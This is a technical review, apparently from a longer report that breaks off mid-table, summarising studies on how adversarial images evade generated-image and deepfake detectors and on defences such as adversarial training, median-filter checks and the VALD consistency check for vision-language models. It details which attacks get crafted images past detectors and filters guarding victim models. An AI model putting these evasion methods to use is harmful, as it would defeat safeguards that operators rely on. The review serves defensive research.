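Carlini and Farid attacked a detector that another team had trained on images from a single GAN. The detector also recognised images from ten other generators and withstood blurring and JPEG compression, but small deliberate changes to the images defeated it.

| Attacker's access | Change allowed | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | One step out of 255 per pixel value | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
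| Full | A visible patch covering 1% of the image | 0.966 | 0.085 |
| Full | One shared change to the inputs of the generator, StyleGAN | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| A similar detector | One step out of 255 per pixel value | 0.96 | 0.22 |

For the last row, the researchers trained their own detector. It was clearly worse than the target, with an AUROC of 0.85, but images altered to fool it also fooled the target. They also attacked the detector by Frank and colleagues, which detects traces of upsampling in an image's frequencies. With full access to that detector, they cut its detection rate for images from one GAN from 99% to 0% by changing the lowest bit of half the pixels.

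Carlini and Farid fooled the detectors with changes roughly ten times smaller than those needed to fool an object classifier on images of the same size. Making a fake look real was also easier than the reverse. Half of the fakes passed as real once 1% of their pixels had changed by one step, while photographs needed changes to almost 7% of their pixels before half were classified as fake. The average change lined up with the 8 by 8 blocks of JPEG, and Carlini and Farid suspect that the detector had learned a compression artifact from its training data. If so, it had the same weakness as the detectors trained on GenImage.

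The defender also has to choose the filter's detector before the attacker acts. Carlini and Farid argue that, over hours or days, this favours the attacker, who needs only one success while the defender has to stop every attempt. A fact-checker examining old news photographs may already know the forger's methods, but a filter has to classify each image immediately. Carlini and Farid still consider detectors worthwhile because they make convincing fakes slower and harder to produce.

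### Newer detectors and attackers without access

*Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) tested four newer detectors against an attacker who cannot see inside them: UnivFD, the detector by Corvi and colleagues, and two versions of DRCT, which learns from photographs and copies of them remade by a diffusion model. The test used 1,500 images. Half were real, and the rest came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, GPT-4o and the Chameleon collection. The attack changed no pixel value by more than 8 steps.

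When the attacker used a single surrogate detector, the average AUROC fell from 0.875 to 0.488, and the size of the drop depended on the surrogate. UnivFD's AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.180 when the surrogate was the version of DRCT that uses CLIP, as UnivFD does, but only to 0.805 with the other version. An attacker who correctly guesses which vision model the detector uses therefore has a large advantage.

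Attackers who combined several surrogates did not need to guess. The strongest attack of this kind cut the average AUROC to 0.02 or less. A single ready-made noise pattern, which attackers could share and add to any image, brought it to between 0.08 and 0.37. An attacker limited to 500 queries did worst, leaving an AUROC of between 0.65 and 0.74. (The paper's text and tables give different averages for these attacks, hence the ranges.)

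These figures probably overstate what a real attacker could do without access to the target detector. All four detectors were trained on the same images, the Stable Diffusion 1.4 part of GenImage, so the surrogates were more like the target than an attacker could normally expect.

Mavali and colleagues also examined why detectors are so fragile. Detectors often rely on faint artifacts, which become fainter as generators improve. An object classifier instead learns meaningful differences, such as those between a cat and a dog.

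### After social-media processing

Compression and resizing damage both the attacker's alterations and the traces a detector relies on. Mavali and colleagues simulated the processing that images undergo on social media, because the platforms' terms restrict tests on the platforms themselves and their processing can change at any time. The typical case shrinks the image to 75% of its size and compresses it as JPEG at quality 50. The severe case blurs the image, halves its size, compresses it at quality 20 and adds noise.

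| Average AUROC of the four detectors | Unprocessed | Typical processing | Severe processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| One surrogate | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| Strongest attack, several surrogates | 0.02 or less | 0.015 | 0.282 |

Typical processing weakened the attack from one surrogate but had almost no effect on the strongest attack. Severe processing weakened both, but it also left two of the four detectors close to guessing even without an attack. UnivFD, the exception, kept an AUROC of 0.897 on severely processed, unattacked images but fell to 0.479 under the strongest attack. Such processing doesn't help a filter that receives files straight from the uploader, so the first column is the relevant one for that filter.

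The strongest attack was also the most visible. On the team's combined scale of image quality, where 100 means closest to the original, its images scored 41. Images from the attack using one surrogate scored 58, and those from the query attack scored 82. Doubling the permitted change to 16 steps lowered image quality considerably but made most attacks only slightly more successful.

### The commercial detector HIVE

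To test a detector outside the laboratory, Mavali and colleagues submitted 200 images to HIVE through its free web interface. They had prepared the altered versions using all four research detectors, without access to HIVE.

| Change allowed | HIVE's average AUROC | Generated images found at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 99% |
| 4 steps out of 255 | 0.868 | 62% |
| 8 steps out of 255 | 0.766 | 30% |

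HIVE withstood the attacks much better than the research detectors did, perhaps because its training data and design differ more from those of the surrogates. HIVE's developers confirmed the results after the team disclosed them.

These averages can mislead when judging a filter, however, because they include photographs that Mavali and colleagues altered to look generated. An attacker who wants an image to pass has no reason to alter other people's photographs. On the Chameleon images, most of HIVE's errors were altered photographs flagged as generated. At its recommended threshold, HIVE still found 72% of the generated images after changes of up to 4 steps and 82% after changes of up to 8 steps, while the share of photographs it judged correctly fell from 82% to 69%. The team thinks that strong noise on high-resolution images can itself look synthetic. In an earlier version of the study,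 accuracy also fell more on photographs (from 99% to 52%) than on generated images (from 96% to 84%).

The Synthbuster images, the other half of the test, may have been easier to get past HIVE. Its accuracy on them fell from 100% to 65% at 8 steps, but the paper does not report errors separately for photographs and fakes. If all the errors were missed fakes, HIVE detected only about 30% of the generated images. HIVE could therefore miss anywhere from about a fifth to well over half of attackers' images, depending on the material.

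### A sturdier vision model

Mavali and colleagues also tried a simple defence. UnivFD consists of CLIP and a small classifier on top of it. They replaced CLIP with RobustCLIP, a version that other researchers had trained further so that small alterations to an image hardly change its description of that image. Only the classifier needed retraining. There are two RobustCLIP models, one trained to withstand changes of 2 steps and the other 4.

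| Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, strongest attack | Generated images found at a 5% false positive rate, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD with ordinary CLIP | 0.914 | about 0 | 0% |
| UnivFD with RobustCLIP, 2 steps | 0.883 | 0.61–0.69 | 17% |
| UnivFD with RobustCLIP, 4 steps | 0.844 | 0.72–0.76 | 30% |

The gain is large for so little work, but the detector becomes somewhat less accurate when nobody attacks. Without an attack, ordinary UnivFD found 66% of the generated images at a 5% false positive rate, and the most robust version found 54%. In the study's threat model, the attacker also has no access to the defended detector. RobustCLIP is available to other researchers, so an attacker could use it as a surrogate and might do considerably better. Mavali and colleagues present the defence as a preliminary demonstration and do not claim it is the best one.

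### Reconstruction-based detectors

AEROBLADE and similar detectors measure how closely a generator's parts can reproduce an image. Two studies from 2026 found that these detectors are at least as fragile as those that use a trained classifier, even though they have no such classifier to fool.

In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked DIRE, AEROBLADE and LaRE², which adds noise to an image's latent and measures how well the denoiser predicts it. They prepared a separate version of each detector for each of four generators (ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX and VQDM) and tested each version on 5,000 photographs and 5,000 generated images. With full access and a limit of 8 steps, the attacks cut the accuracy of all twelve versions to almost 0%. With a limit of one step, AEROBLADE still classified about 20% of the images correctly.

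The team then gave the attacker progressively less information about the detector. The attacks usually still worked when the target detector had been trained on images from a different generator or used a different method. When the attacker knew neither the generator nor the method, average accuracy was between 49% and 52%.

Jiang and colleagues found that these detectors scored 50% because they tended to give every altered image the same label, rather than guessing, and half of the test images were real. The team also tested the detectors on pure noise to see how they label images they cannot interpret. AEROBLADE labeled all of it real, while the version of DIRE trained on ADM labeled all of it generated. If altered images trigger the same default, as the team argues, an attack that transfers to AEROBLADE would get the image past the filter. The same attack could fail against that version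 of DIRE, which would flag the image for the wrong reason. The 50% accuracy therefore doesn't measure how many attackers' images would get through.

As a control, Jiang and colleagues added random noise with the same limit of 8 steps. DIRE was still about 85% accurate on FLUX images and LaRE² about 75%, so the deliberate pattern in the attacks matters more than the amount of change.

Their explanation is that the signal these detectors use is very weak. If φ(x) is the reconstruction error that the detector computes for an image x, the relative effect of an attack is

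ρ(x) = ‖φ(x_adv) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

For DIRE, ρ averaged about 0.9, so a barely visible alteration changed the detector's evidence by almost its full size. ρ was lower for LaRE². The effect on AEROBLADE was asymmetric because its error cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit. This favors an attacker who wants a fake to look real, since they have to raise the error.

This weakness also undermines the defense of cleaning images with a diffusion model before detection, which left accuracy close to 50% in most cases. Even on unattacked images, accuracy dropped to 63% for DIRE, 51% for LaRE² and 54% for AEROBLADE. According to Jiang and colleagues, the cleaning erases the small differences that the detectors measure. It also sends every photograph through a generator, much as laundering does. Training on attacked images helped LaRE² somewhat but not DIRE.

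In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko and colleagues tested three detectors that need no training, AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD, on 100 photographs and 300 images from Midjourney v5, Flux.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5. They altered only the generated images, which makes their results easier to apply to a filter. All three detectors generally performed at or below chance once the attacker could change pixel values by 3 or 4 steps, though RDD withstood slightly larger changes than the others.

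Demchenko and colleagues explain that the usual distinction between attackers with full access to the detector and those with none hardly applies to these detectors. They use an autoencoder in place of a classifier, and an attacker who made the image with an open generator already has the matching autoencoder. If the defender uses that autoencoder, the attacker in effect has full access; otherwise, the detector may miss the image even without an attack. The attacks also carried over from one autoencoder to another, so keeping the choice of autoencoder secret would help little.

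Light JPEG compression, at quality 90, slightly improved detection of the altered images by damaging the alterations. Stronger compression did more damage to the traces the detectors rely on, and altered fakes still passed as real when the team compared them with equally compressed photographs. The more effective of the two attacks also changed the images more visibly.

Demchenko and colleagues found one result that favours the defender. The full version of RDD includes a score that measures how well a diffusion model can process the image's latent. In a test on 100 Midjourney images, this score became more accurate as the attack grew stronger, because the alterations meant to hide one trace moved the image away from what the model handles well. The benefit was considerably smaller against the more effective attack.

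### Face-forgery detectors and an open contest

Face-forgery detectors are vulnerable too. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) attacked five of them, including two that analyse frequencies, with a limit of 9 steps. All five were trained on FaceForensics++, a dataset of swapped and re-enacted faces. The strongest attack succeeded in 99.6% of cases when the attacker had full access to the target detector, and in 89.8% when the attacker developed the attack on a detector with a different architecture.

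The success rate fell to between 65% and 67% on Celeb-DF-V2, a second dataset that the detectors were not trained on. Some of those successes are errors the detectors would have made without an attack, because Serrano and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, and the detectors' average AUROC on this dataset was only 0.798 before any attack. The study used face swaps and re-enactments, so it does not cover portraits redrawn by a latent diffusion model.

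In the tests so far, small research teams chose both the attacks and the targets. In the AADD-2025 contest, the organizers chose the targets and the participants designed the attacks. Battiato, Casu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, gave participants sixteen sets of fakes from GANs and diffusion models. Participants had to get the fakes past several classifiers, including some "blind" ones, presumably models they could not inspect. Thirteen teams submitted solutions. Visible changes lowered the score, which combined the success rate with SSIM, a measure of similarity in which 1 means identical.

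The top three teams used different approaches but finished within about 2% of each other (2,740, 2,709 and 2,679 points), so getting past these classifiers evidently did not depend on one technique. The leading entries had SSIM values from 0.74 to 0.93, while the attacks by Mavali and colleagues averaged between 0.87 and 0.94, so some contest images were changed more than those in the laboratory tests. Battiato and colleagues report that methods working in a generator's latent space beat those that alter pixels, so generative methods can also produce images that pass detectors.

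### One image for two targets

In all these tests, the image had only one task. The attacker started with a fake and succeeded as soon as the detector accepted it. Someone attacking a victim model behind a filter needs an image x′ that meets two conditions:

f(x′) = the answer the attacker wants

g(x′) < τ

Here f is the victim model, g is the detector's score and τ is the threshold above which the filter blocks an image. The attack succeeds only if both conditions hold. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) explains that this makes such detectors harder to evaluate than ordinary classifiers, because the attacker has to choose how much weight to give each aim. If the weights are poorly chosen, the image fools only one of the two models. A low success rate may therefore be due to a poorly tuned attack rather than a good detector.

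Nobody appears to have measured how much harder a latent diffusion attack becomes when it must also fool a generated-image detector. The closest measurement concerns face recognition. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that combine a recogniser with a spoof detector, which looks for signs that the camera is seeing a printed or displayed face. The attacker starts with a spoof image, which the detector would normally catch, and may change pixel values by up to 10 steps. This resembles an attacker who starts with a generated image and faces a detector that normally catches that generator's images.

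The team had access to one spoof detector and tested the results on that detector and on a second one it had not used. The table shows one series of tests, on 1,000 pairs of faces.

| Attack | Unseen recognisers fooled | Recogniser and known spoof detector both fooled | Recogniser and unseen spoof detector both fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the recogniser only | 21–25% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Aimed at both, simplest version | 21–25% | 40.9% | 9.2% |
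| Aimed at both, full method | 41–45% | 56.2% | 37.2% |

The joint rates in the last two rows can exceed the rates for unseen recognisers because they apparently also include the recogniser the attacker had access to. Joint success would be lower for an attacker with access to neither model.

The spoof detector worked very well against attackers who ignored it. Across all the attacks Zhou and colleagues ran on their main dataset, those aimed only at the recogniser fooled both the recogniser and the detector in less than 5% of cases, while those that used the full method against both succeeded in 12% to 57%.

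Adding the second aim barely reduced the attack's success against the recogniser, as the first two rows show. Fooling an unfamiliar detector was harder, and the simplest version succeeded in only 9.2% of cases. The images made with the full method scored better on two quality measures than those from attacks on the recogniser alone, probably because the features that reveal a spoof also make a picture look worse. Removing visible flaws from a generated image might likewise make it look better, but removing decoder traces would not, because people cannot see them.

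*Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components* (2023) reports an even higher success rate, up to 100%, in another test on face recognition. The attack targeted two parts of one system, the model that locates a face and the model that identifies it. Neither part looks for signs of forgery, so the result shows only that one image can fool two models at once.

Older work on adversarial-input detectors gives conflicting estimates of how well they hold up when the attacker also targets them. In *When Not to Classify* (2017), an attacker with full access fooled both the classifier and the detector in at most about 25% of attempts, though the detector also flagged 14% of harmless images. In *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* (2020), the success rate of one standard attack on a set of ImageNet photographs fell from 100% to 43% once the image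 also had to pass the paper's detector. Another attack evaded the detector to some extent, but it made much larger changes, left the images very noisy and took far more computing time.

Other researchers found that attackers gave up very little by also targeting the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes attacks that defeated ten detectors and needed only slightly larger changes on simple datasets. In *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), the attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 1.7% of the images. The researchers then repeatedly retrained the detector on the newest attack images, but each time they still found others that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

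If the attacker has full access, fooling a generated-image detector as well as the victim model may well require little additional change to the image. The detectors Carlini and Farid tested were fooled by changes about ten times smaller than those needed to fool an object classifier. The two goals also need not conflict much, since an attack like DiffAttack misleads the victim through content and texture, while many detectors rely on fine detail. Attackers who know neither the victim nor the detector face a harder task, because the image has to transfer to both.

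## Defence trials: hardened detectors and detectors of the attack itself

Researchers have tried to protect filters in two ways. Some harden a generated-image detector so that small deliberate changes no longer fool it. Others look for signs of the attack, regardless of where the image came from. In both cases, the results depend heavily on whether the attacker could adapt to the defence. If the attack images were made before the defence, the trial only measures protection against attackers who do not know about it.

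### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own detector while they train it. For each training image x with the correct label y, they search for a slightly altered copy x′ that raises the detector's loss L as much as possible. The detector f then learns from both:

total loss = L(f(x), y) + λ · L(f(x′), y)

The weight λ sets how much the altered copies count in training. The developers compute new copies as the detector changes, so it keeps training on attacks that work against its current version.

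In *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training on three collections of face photographs and two of generated faces. Before this training, an attacker with full access to a standard network, ResNet-50, cut its accuracy from nearly 100% to 0% on all five collections. After adversarial training on all five, ResNet-50 correctly classified between 71% and almost 100% of the attacked images across the collections. The trial used the same attack method for training and testing, so it does not cover other methods.

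The hardened detector did much worse on faces from collections it had not been trained on. The table shows its accuracy after training on only one collection of photographs (LFW) and one of generated faces (SFHQ).

| Test images | Ordinary detector, no attack | Hardened detector, no attack | Hardened detector, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW photographs (familiar) | 100% | 92.7% | 64.1% |
| SFHQ generated faces (familiar) | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
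| CelebA photographs (new) | 94.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Selfie photographs (new) | 41.4% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| SDFace generated faces (new) | 86.9% | 99.4% | 64.5% |

The hardened detector flagged 98% of the unattacked CelebA photographs as generated, so a filter built on it would block almost every portrait from a new source. When Sun and colleagues trained on CelebA and SDFace instead, the share of unattacked SFHQ faces that ResNet-50 correctly flagged as generated fell from 100% to 1.5%, so a filter built on that version would let through almost every face from a new generator. In a test on pictures without faces, the hardened network gave every image the same label, so its accuracy was 67.62% with or without an attack.

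Sun and colleagues got better results by combining adversarial training with DIRE, a reconstruction-based detector. After training on all five collections, this combination classified at least 99.9% of the attacked images correctly. Even without adversarial training, DIRE's accuracy under attack ranged from 39% to almost 100%. Jiang and colleagues, however, reduced it to almost zero. The difference may lie in the attack. Sun's published algorithm calculates the attack on the image itself and leaves out the reconstruction step, so it does not target the whole detector. The near-perfect figures are therefore little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attack that includes that step.

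### Training on images from the generator itself

Pixel noise is not the only way to fool a detector. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, changed only the random noise from which Stable Diffusion 1.4 starts. They gave it a prompt c, such as "photo of a backpack", and a starting noise z, and ran a detector D on the finished picture. If the detector flagged it, they adjusted the starting noise and generated the picture again:

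z ← z − η · ∇L(D(G(z, c)), real)

G is the whole generator, including its decoder, and η is the step size. The loss measures how far the detector's output is from "real", so each step produces a picture that the detector scores as more like a photograph. The team calls the results on-manifold adversarial images because they stay within the range of pictures the generator can produce.

The attack worked for all 1,000 prompts against both detectors tested, a ResNet-50 and a simple classifier on top of CLIP. Many attempts took only about ten steps. Both detectors had been trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the adversarial pictures came out of the same decoder as those training pictures. Any trace the decoder leaves should still have been present, so the detectors must have relied at least partly on something else. An attacker who works on the latent may find the trace hard to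 remove, but can fool detectors like these without removing it.

Zhou and colleagues argue that detectors learn patterns that depend on the starting noise and do not carry over to other generators. They call this latent prior bias. Their retraining results are better evidence for it than the attack's success, since neural networks are generally easy to fool for anyone who can follow their gradients. They added 6,000 of the adversarial images to the training data and fine-tuned the CLIP detector with LoRA, a technique that trains a small number of added weights. Its average accuracy on GenImage rose from 79.2% to 94.6%. The same model trained on images with adversarial pixel noise reached only 82% to 83%, so extra training alone does not explain the gain.

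The improvement was uneven. The hardened CLIP detector found 96.8% of the images in GenImage++, the team's own collection from Flux, Stable Diffusion 3 and two older models. It contains no photographs, so the test couldn't measure false positives. On Chameleon, the collection of realistic pictures shared online, the detector found only 34% of the generated images and flagged 10% of the real ones. ResNet-50 gained four percentage points on GenImage, but its accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself fell from 99% to 84%.

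The team then repeated the latent attack with full access to the hardened detectors, so that the attacker could adapt to them. This trial is the most relevant to adversarial images made with latent diffusion.

| CLIP detector | Attacks that succeeded | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 75% | 44 |
| Hardened, only the final classifier retrained | 57% | 63 |
| Hardened with LoRA | 25% | 161 |

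Hardening with LoRA cut the attack's success rate from 75% of the 100 prompts to 25% and made attacks slower. The original attack, which used several starting points per prompt, eventually succeeded on every prompt, compared with 75% here without hardening, so an attacker with time for more attempts could probably exceed 25%. However, the trial had no victim model, and someone attacking through a filter would have to find starting noise that misleads both the detector and the victim.

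### Splitting the spectrum between detectors

An older defence makes the attacker fool several detectors that look at different frequencies in the same image. Ensembles of ordinary detectors often fail because their members learn the same weaknesses. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2022), in *D4*, noticed that traces of generation are spread so widely across an image's frequencies that a detector can work with about 6% of them. They built four detectors, gave each a separate set of frequencies and hardened each with adversarial training. To keep any detector from being an easy target, they ranked the frequencies by how much an attack exploits them and assigned them to the detectors in turn.

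The team also estimated how much this restricts the attacker. Let g be the gradient of one member's loss, γ the increase in loss needed to fool it, and ε the size of the permitted change, measured by the L2 norm. The number k of independent directions in which an attacker can fool one member is at most

k = ε²‖g‖² / γ²

If n similar members use separate frequencies, and a single vote is enough to flag an image, the number of directions that fool all of them falls to about

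k = ε²‖g‖² / (nγ²)

With four members, there are about a quarter as many directions for the attacker to find. This result assumes that the loss changes linearly with the image, which is only approximately true and only for small changes.

The trial tested whether six attacks could get bedroom pictures generated by a latent diffusion model past the detector D4. The attacker could submit up to 50,000 queries per attack, which would cost roughly $50 to $75 at commercial prices, but could not see inside the detector. The most successful attack got 28% of the pictures past D4, and the others got between 0% and 8% past it. Each of the four baseline detectors, including a hardened one that used the whole spectrum, failed more than 90% of the time against at least one attack. D4's robustness came with lower average precision on unattacked images, at 93% compared with 98% for the single hardened detector.

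D4's attackers could adapt their images using its verdicts, but they had neither full access to it nor surrogate detectors. Hooda and colleagues left defence against attackers with full access to future work. Mavali and colleagues later found that attacks prepared on several surrogates did far more damage than attacks limited to 500 queries. D4 was also poor at recognising images from unfamiliar generators, with an average precision of 70% and 79% on two other diffusion models and 59% to 67% on three GANs. D4 is still a useful demonstration of the idea, but the trial gives little evidence of how it would perform against current generators and attacks.

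### Harder statistics and an attacker who adapts

*On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, from June 2026, avoids adversarial training and tests other defences against a 2024 attack by Abdullah and colleagues. The attack fine-tunes the image generator until its pictures fool a surrogate detector, and adds no noise to the finished pictures. Six of seven recent detectors were at most 66% accurate on these pictures, and the best, D³, reached 81.9%.

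The proposed remedy adds statistics that the attack was not designed to control. The most important is kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur:

kurtosis = average of (v − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here v is a value, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation. The fourth power gives a very large weight to outliers, such as the sharp spectral peaks that upsampling leaves. An attack may bring the mean and variance of a picture's frequencies close to those of photographs without removing these peaks.

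With this and other changes, D³'s accuracy rose from 81.9% to 97.2%. The comparison was not quite even, because the new version's training data included unattacked pictures from the same source as the attack images. But that alone doesn't explain the gain, since versions using only lower-order statistics scored between 79% and 85%. The role of the spectral peaks is less clear. The module added to D³ calculates kurtosis across three feature vectors of the image, not across its frequencies, so the spectral-peak explanation fits the older detectors in the study better.

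One of these, a detector that reads frequencies directly, had lost 53% to 88% of its recall (the share of generated images it finds) to the three versions of the attack. The modified detector lost 10% to 28%, but these attack images were made before the defence existed. When the researchers ran a preliminary attack that also matched the kurtosis of real images, the modified detector lost about 30% of its recall, more than in any earlier test. They say this result needs further experiments, but it suggests that part of the protection came from the attacker not knowing which statistic to imitate.

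According to the study, an attacker can also respond to adversarial training by training a surrogate in the same way and making new images against it, which still considerably weaken the hardened detector. This conclusion seems to come from Abdullah and colleagues' earlier work, because the 2026 study did not harden a detector by adversarial training and attack it again. It did test images made with a hardened surrogate. The original D³ classified 75% of that set correctly, compared with 79% of the set made with the ordinary surrogate, while the modified D³ scored 92% and 91%. However, the attackers in this test had adapted to an older defence and knew nothing about the modified D³.

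### Looking for the attack

Most detectors of the attack build on the idea behind feature squeezing, which compares a model's outputs for an image and a simplified copy. Adversarial noise is tuned to particular pixel values, so blurring or filtering can spoil its effect, while a harmless photograph should get much the same output as before. If T is the filter and f the model's score, the signal is

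s(x) = |f(T(x)) − f(x)|

and a large value suggests an attack.

In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) tested several such signals after taking part in the ImageCLEF 2026 deepfake contest. The contest had one task for making fakes and another for detecting them. For the first task, they generated 1,002 portraits with FLUX.1-dev, a latent diffusion model, and added noise that changed each pixel value by at most 2 steps out of 255. They designed the noise to fool twelve detectors at once and simulated JPEG compression during the attack so that the noise would survive it. The portraits evaded the organisers' detectors in 90% of cases and other participants' detectors in 58%.

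The team first tried to recognise these images by cropping them in three ways and recording how the scores of eight detectors changed. A classifier trained on the 24 changes had an AUROC of 0.98 in a pilot test. On the contest's own images, it also responded to JPEG compression. Its estimated false positive rate was 7% for files with high JPEG quality and 87% for those with the lowest.

The team next tried to detect adversarial images by measuring how far an image's internal features in a vision model lay from those of ordinary images. In a pilot with 100 images per category, the method achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.0. On all 24,404 contest images, it detected none of the team's own 1,002 adversarial portraits. The larger collection was so varied that distances that had looked unusual in the pilot no longer did.

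The third, simpler signal used a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3 by 3 block around it and so removes small, isolated deviations. The team measured how much filtering changed a detector's raw score, before its conversion into a probability. Using the raw score matters because a probability close to 0 or 1 hardly moves even when the raw score changes a lot. For one detector, filtering shifted the raw score by an average of 31 points on adversarial images and 0.85 on real ones. After conversion to a probability and back, the shift on adversarial images shrank to 0.3. An operator using a commercial service that returns only a rounded percentage would probably lose the signal.

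Kim and colleagues compared six detectors built on the same version of CLIP. Only Effort worked well on all four kinds of attacked image. The table gives AUROCs for separating adversarial from clean images.

| Attacked images | Effort, original files | Effort, after JPEG at quality 80 | Other five detectors, original files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's contest portraits | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.41–0.91 |
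| Generated images from several sources | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.50–0.78 |
| Face swaps | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64–0.77 |
| Re-enacted faces | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.55–0.78 |

At JPEG quality 70 or below, no combination of filters gave a usable signal, and the AUROC for face swaps was 0.47. Many social networks compress images below quality 70, so the method suits systems that receive the original files.

The team could not explain why Effort did so much better than the others. Its best result, 0.98, came from the contest portraits, which the team had made by attacking twelve detectors, including Effort. The attacks in the other three rows had targeted different detectors. An earlier test also suggests the signal is strongest in the model under attack. Images made to fool one detector were easy to recognise from that detector's reaction to the filter, with an AUROC of 0.997, but three other detectors scored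 between 0.09 and 0.38 on the same images. An operator protecting a victim model would therefore probably do better to filter the image and watch that model's output than to rely on a deepfake detector's reaction.

None of the attackers in these tests knew about the median filter, but they could have accounted for it when computing their attacks, as the team did with JPEG compression. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed to fool Effort might evade both the detector and the filtering check.

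For the contest's detection task, the team submitted an ordinary combination of two deepfake detectors, without any of these checks. It recognised 99.4% of the organisers' fakes and 88.2% of the participants', but it also flagged 43% of the real images in one set and 57% in another. The team blames a rule that flagged an image whenever both detectors gave it a probability above 4% of being fake. On the images used to choose the threshold, this rule caught 825 more of the 5,000 fakes (16.5%) and flagged 392 more of the 2,000 real images (19.6%). The raw counts made the rule look worthwhile because the set contained more fakes than real images. In the contest, the share of real images flagged was more than twice that 19.6%, so the detectors probably also had trouble with unfamiliar photographs.

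### Reconstruction by a diffusion model

A defender can use a diffusion model instead of a median filter. Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, reconstructed each image as DIRE does. But they trained their classifier to separate attacked images from harmless ones using the reconstruction itself, not its difference from the original. The idea is that the diffusion model has learned what ordinary images look like, so its reconstruction of an adversarial image contains characteristic distortions.

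The dataset for each attack contained 10,000 harmless and 10,000 successfully attacked ImageNet pictures, with a tenth held back for testing. The classifier was 93% accurate on one standard attack when it could change pixel values by at most 1 level out of 255, and at least 98% accurate when the limit was 2 levels or more. This accuracy required many denoising steps. With 250 steps instead of 1,000, accuracy on the 1-level attack fell to 53%, which is close to guessing.

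The classifier also recognised every DiffAttack image in the test and flagged only 0.2% of the harmless ones. This is one of the few published results for an attack that works in a diffusion model's latent space, but the classifier may have recognised either the effect of the attack or traces of Stable Diffusion's decoder, which the images had passed through. Lorenz and colleagues do not describe testing it on harmless photographs passed through the same decoder, which would have distinguished the two. If it was recognising the decoder, it was acting as a generated-image detector and would also flag real photographs laundered through the decoder.

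All these figures are for attacks that the classifier had seen in training. It also worked well on stronger versions of the same attacks, but it detected very few unfamiliar ones. The team did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it, and recommends it only as an addition to other defences.

### Checking a vision-language model for consistency

Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026), in *VALD*, protect models that describe or answer questions about pictures. Their attacker wants a plausible but wrong answer, for example a caption about a fire hydrant for a picture of a dog with a frisbee. The defence needs no training and proceeds in stages:

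1. It makes ten altered copies of the image by cropping, blurring, compressing or masking some pixels, and compares the vision encoder's descriptions of the copies with that of the original. If they are similar enough on average, the model answers as usual.
2. Otherwise, the model writes a caption for the original and for each copy. If the captions agree, the original caption stands.
3. If they disagree, a larger language model combines them into one caption, keeping what most of them have in common.

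The threshold for the first stage comes from clean images alone and lets about 95% of them pass, so the defender needs no examples of the attack. Most images take almost no extra time (1.9 seconds instead of 1.8), but a suspicious one that goes through every stage takes about 23 seconds.

Kadvil and colleagues tested VALD on three small vision-language models and three attacks that add faint noise. It passed 93% to 96% of the clean images and recognised 91% to 99.9% of the attacked ones. It also repaired most of the damage. On one model, the strongest attack reduced the similarity between the model's captions and human-written ones from 0.72 to 0.27, and VALD restored it to 0.72. A false alarm does less harm here than in a filter that blocks images, because the user still gets an answer.

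One of the attacks, M-Attack, includes cropping in its calculations and so is partly adapted to the defence. When VALD used only crops, it gave no protection against M-Attack, and caption similarity was 0.36 both with and without the defence. The full mix of alterations raised this to 0.67. An attacker who prepared for the whole mix might also remove that protection, but the main trials do not include such an attack.

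### Images that a decoder has already written

Most of these trials added pixel noise to photographs or to finished pictures from a generator. The ImageCLEF study shows that such noise can also be detected in generated pictures. The team added noise to contest portraits produced by a latent diffusion decoder, and the median filter still revealed the altered portraits. The order matters because nothing had smoothed the noise, which was added after decoding.

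DiffAttack and AdvDiff make the adversarial change before decoding, and the decoder turns it into texture, colour and shape. A median filter removes few of these features, so the victim's answer may stay wrong after filtering and change too little for a detector to notice. This fits the results for SHIFT, the diffusion attack on game-playing agents, which two simple detectors missed entirely although they caught most pixel noise.

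A stronger alteration may do better. In the AdvDiff trials, cleaning the images with DiffPure lowered the attack's success rate against ResNet-50 by 58 percentage points. The classifier's prediction must therefore have changed for at least 58% of the images, and a defender could have flagged those by comparing predictions before and after cleaning. This check would also raise false alarms, because cleaning changes the prediction for some harmless images.

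VALD would probably miss TRAP, the attack on agents that choose between pictures, because TRAP works through the visible content and random noise did not stop it. The vision encoder should therefore produce similar embeddings for a TRAP picture and its blurred or cropped copies, and the captions should agree. Nothing in the image is inconsistent, though it has been optimised to influence the agent.

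### What each strategy catches

The two strategies make different mistakes on the four combinations of origin and purpose.

| Image | Hardened generated-image detector | Detector of the attack |
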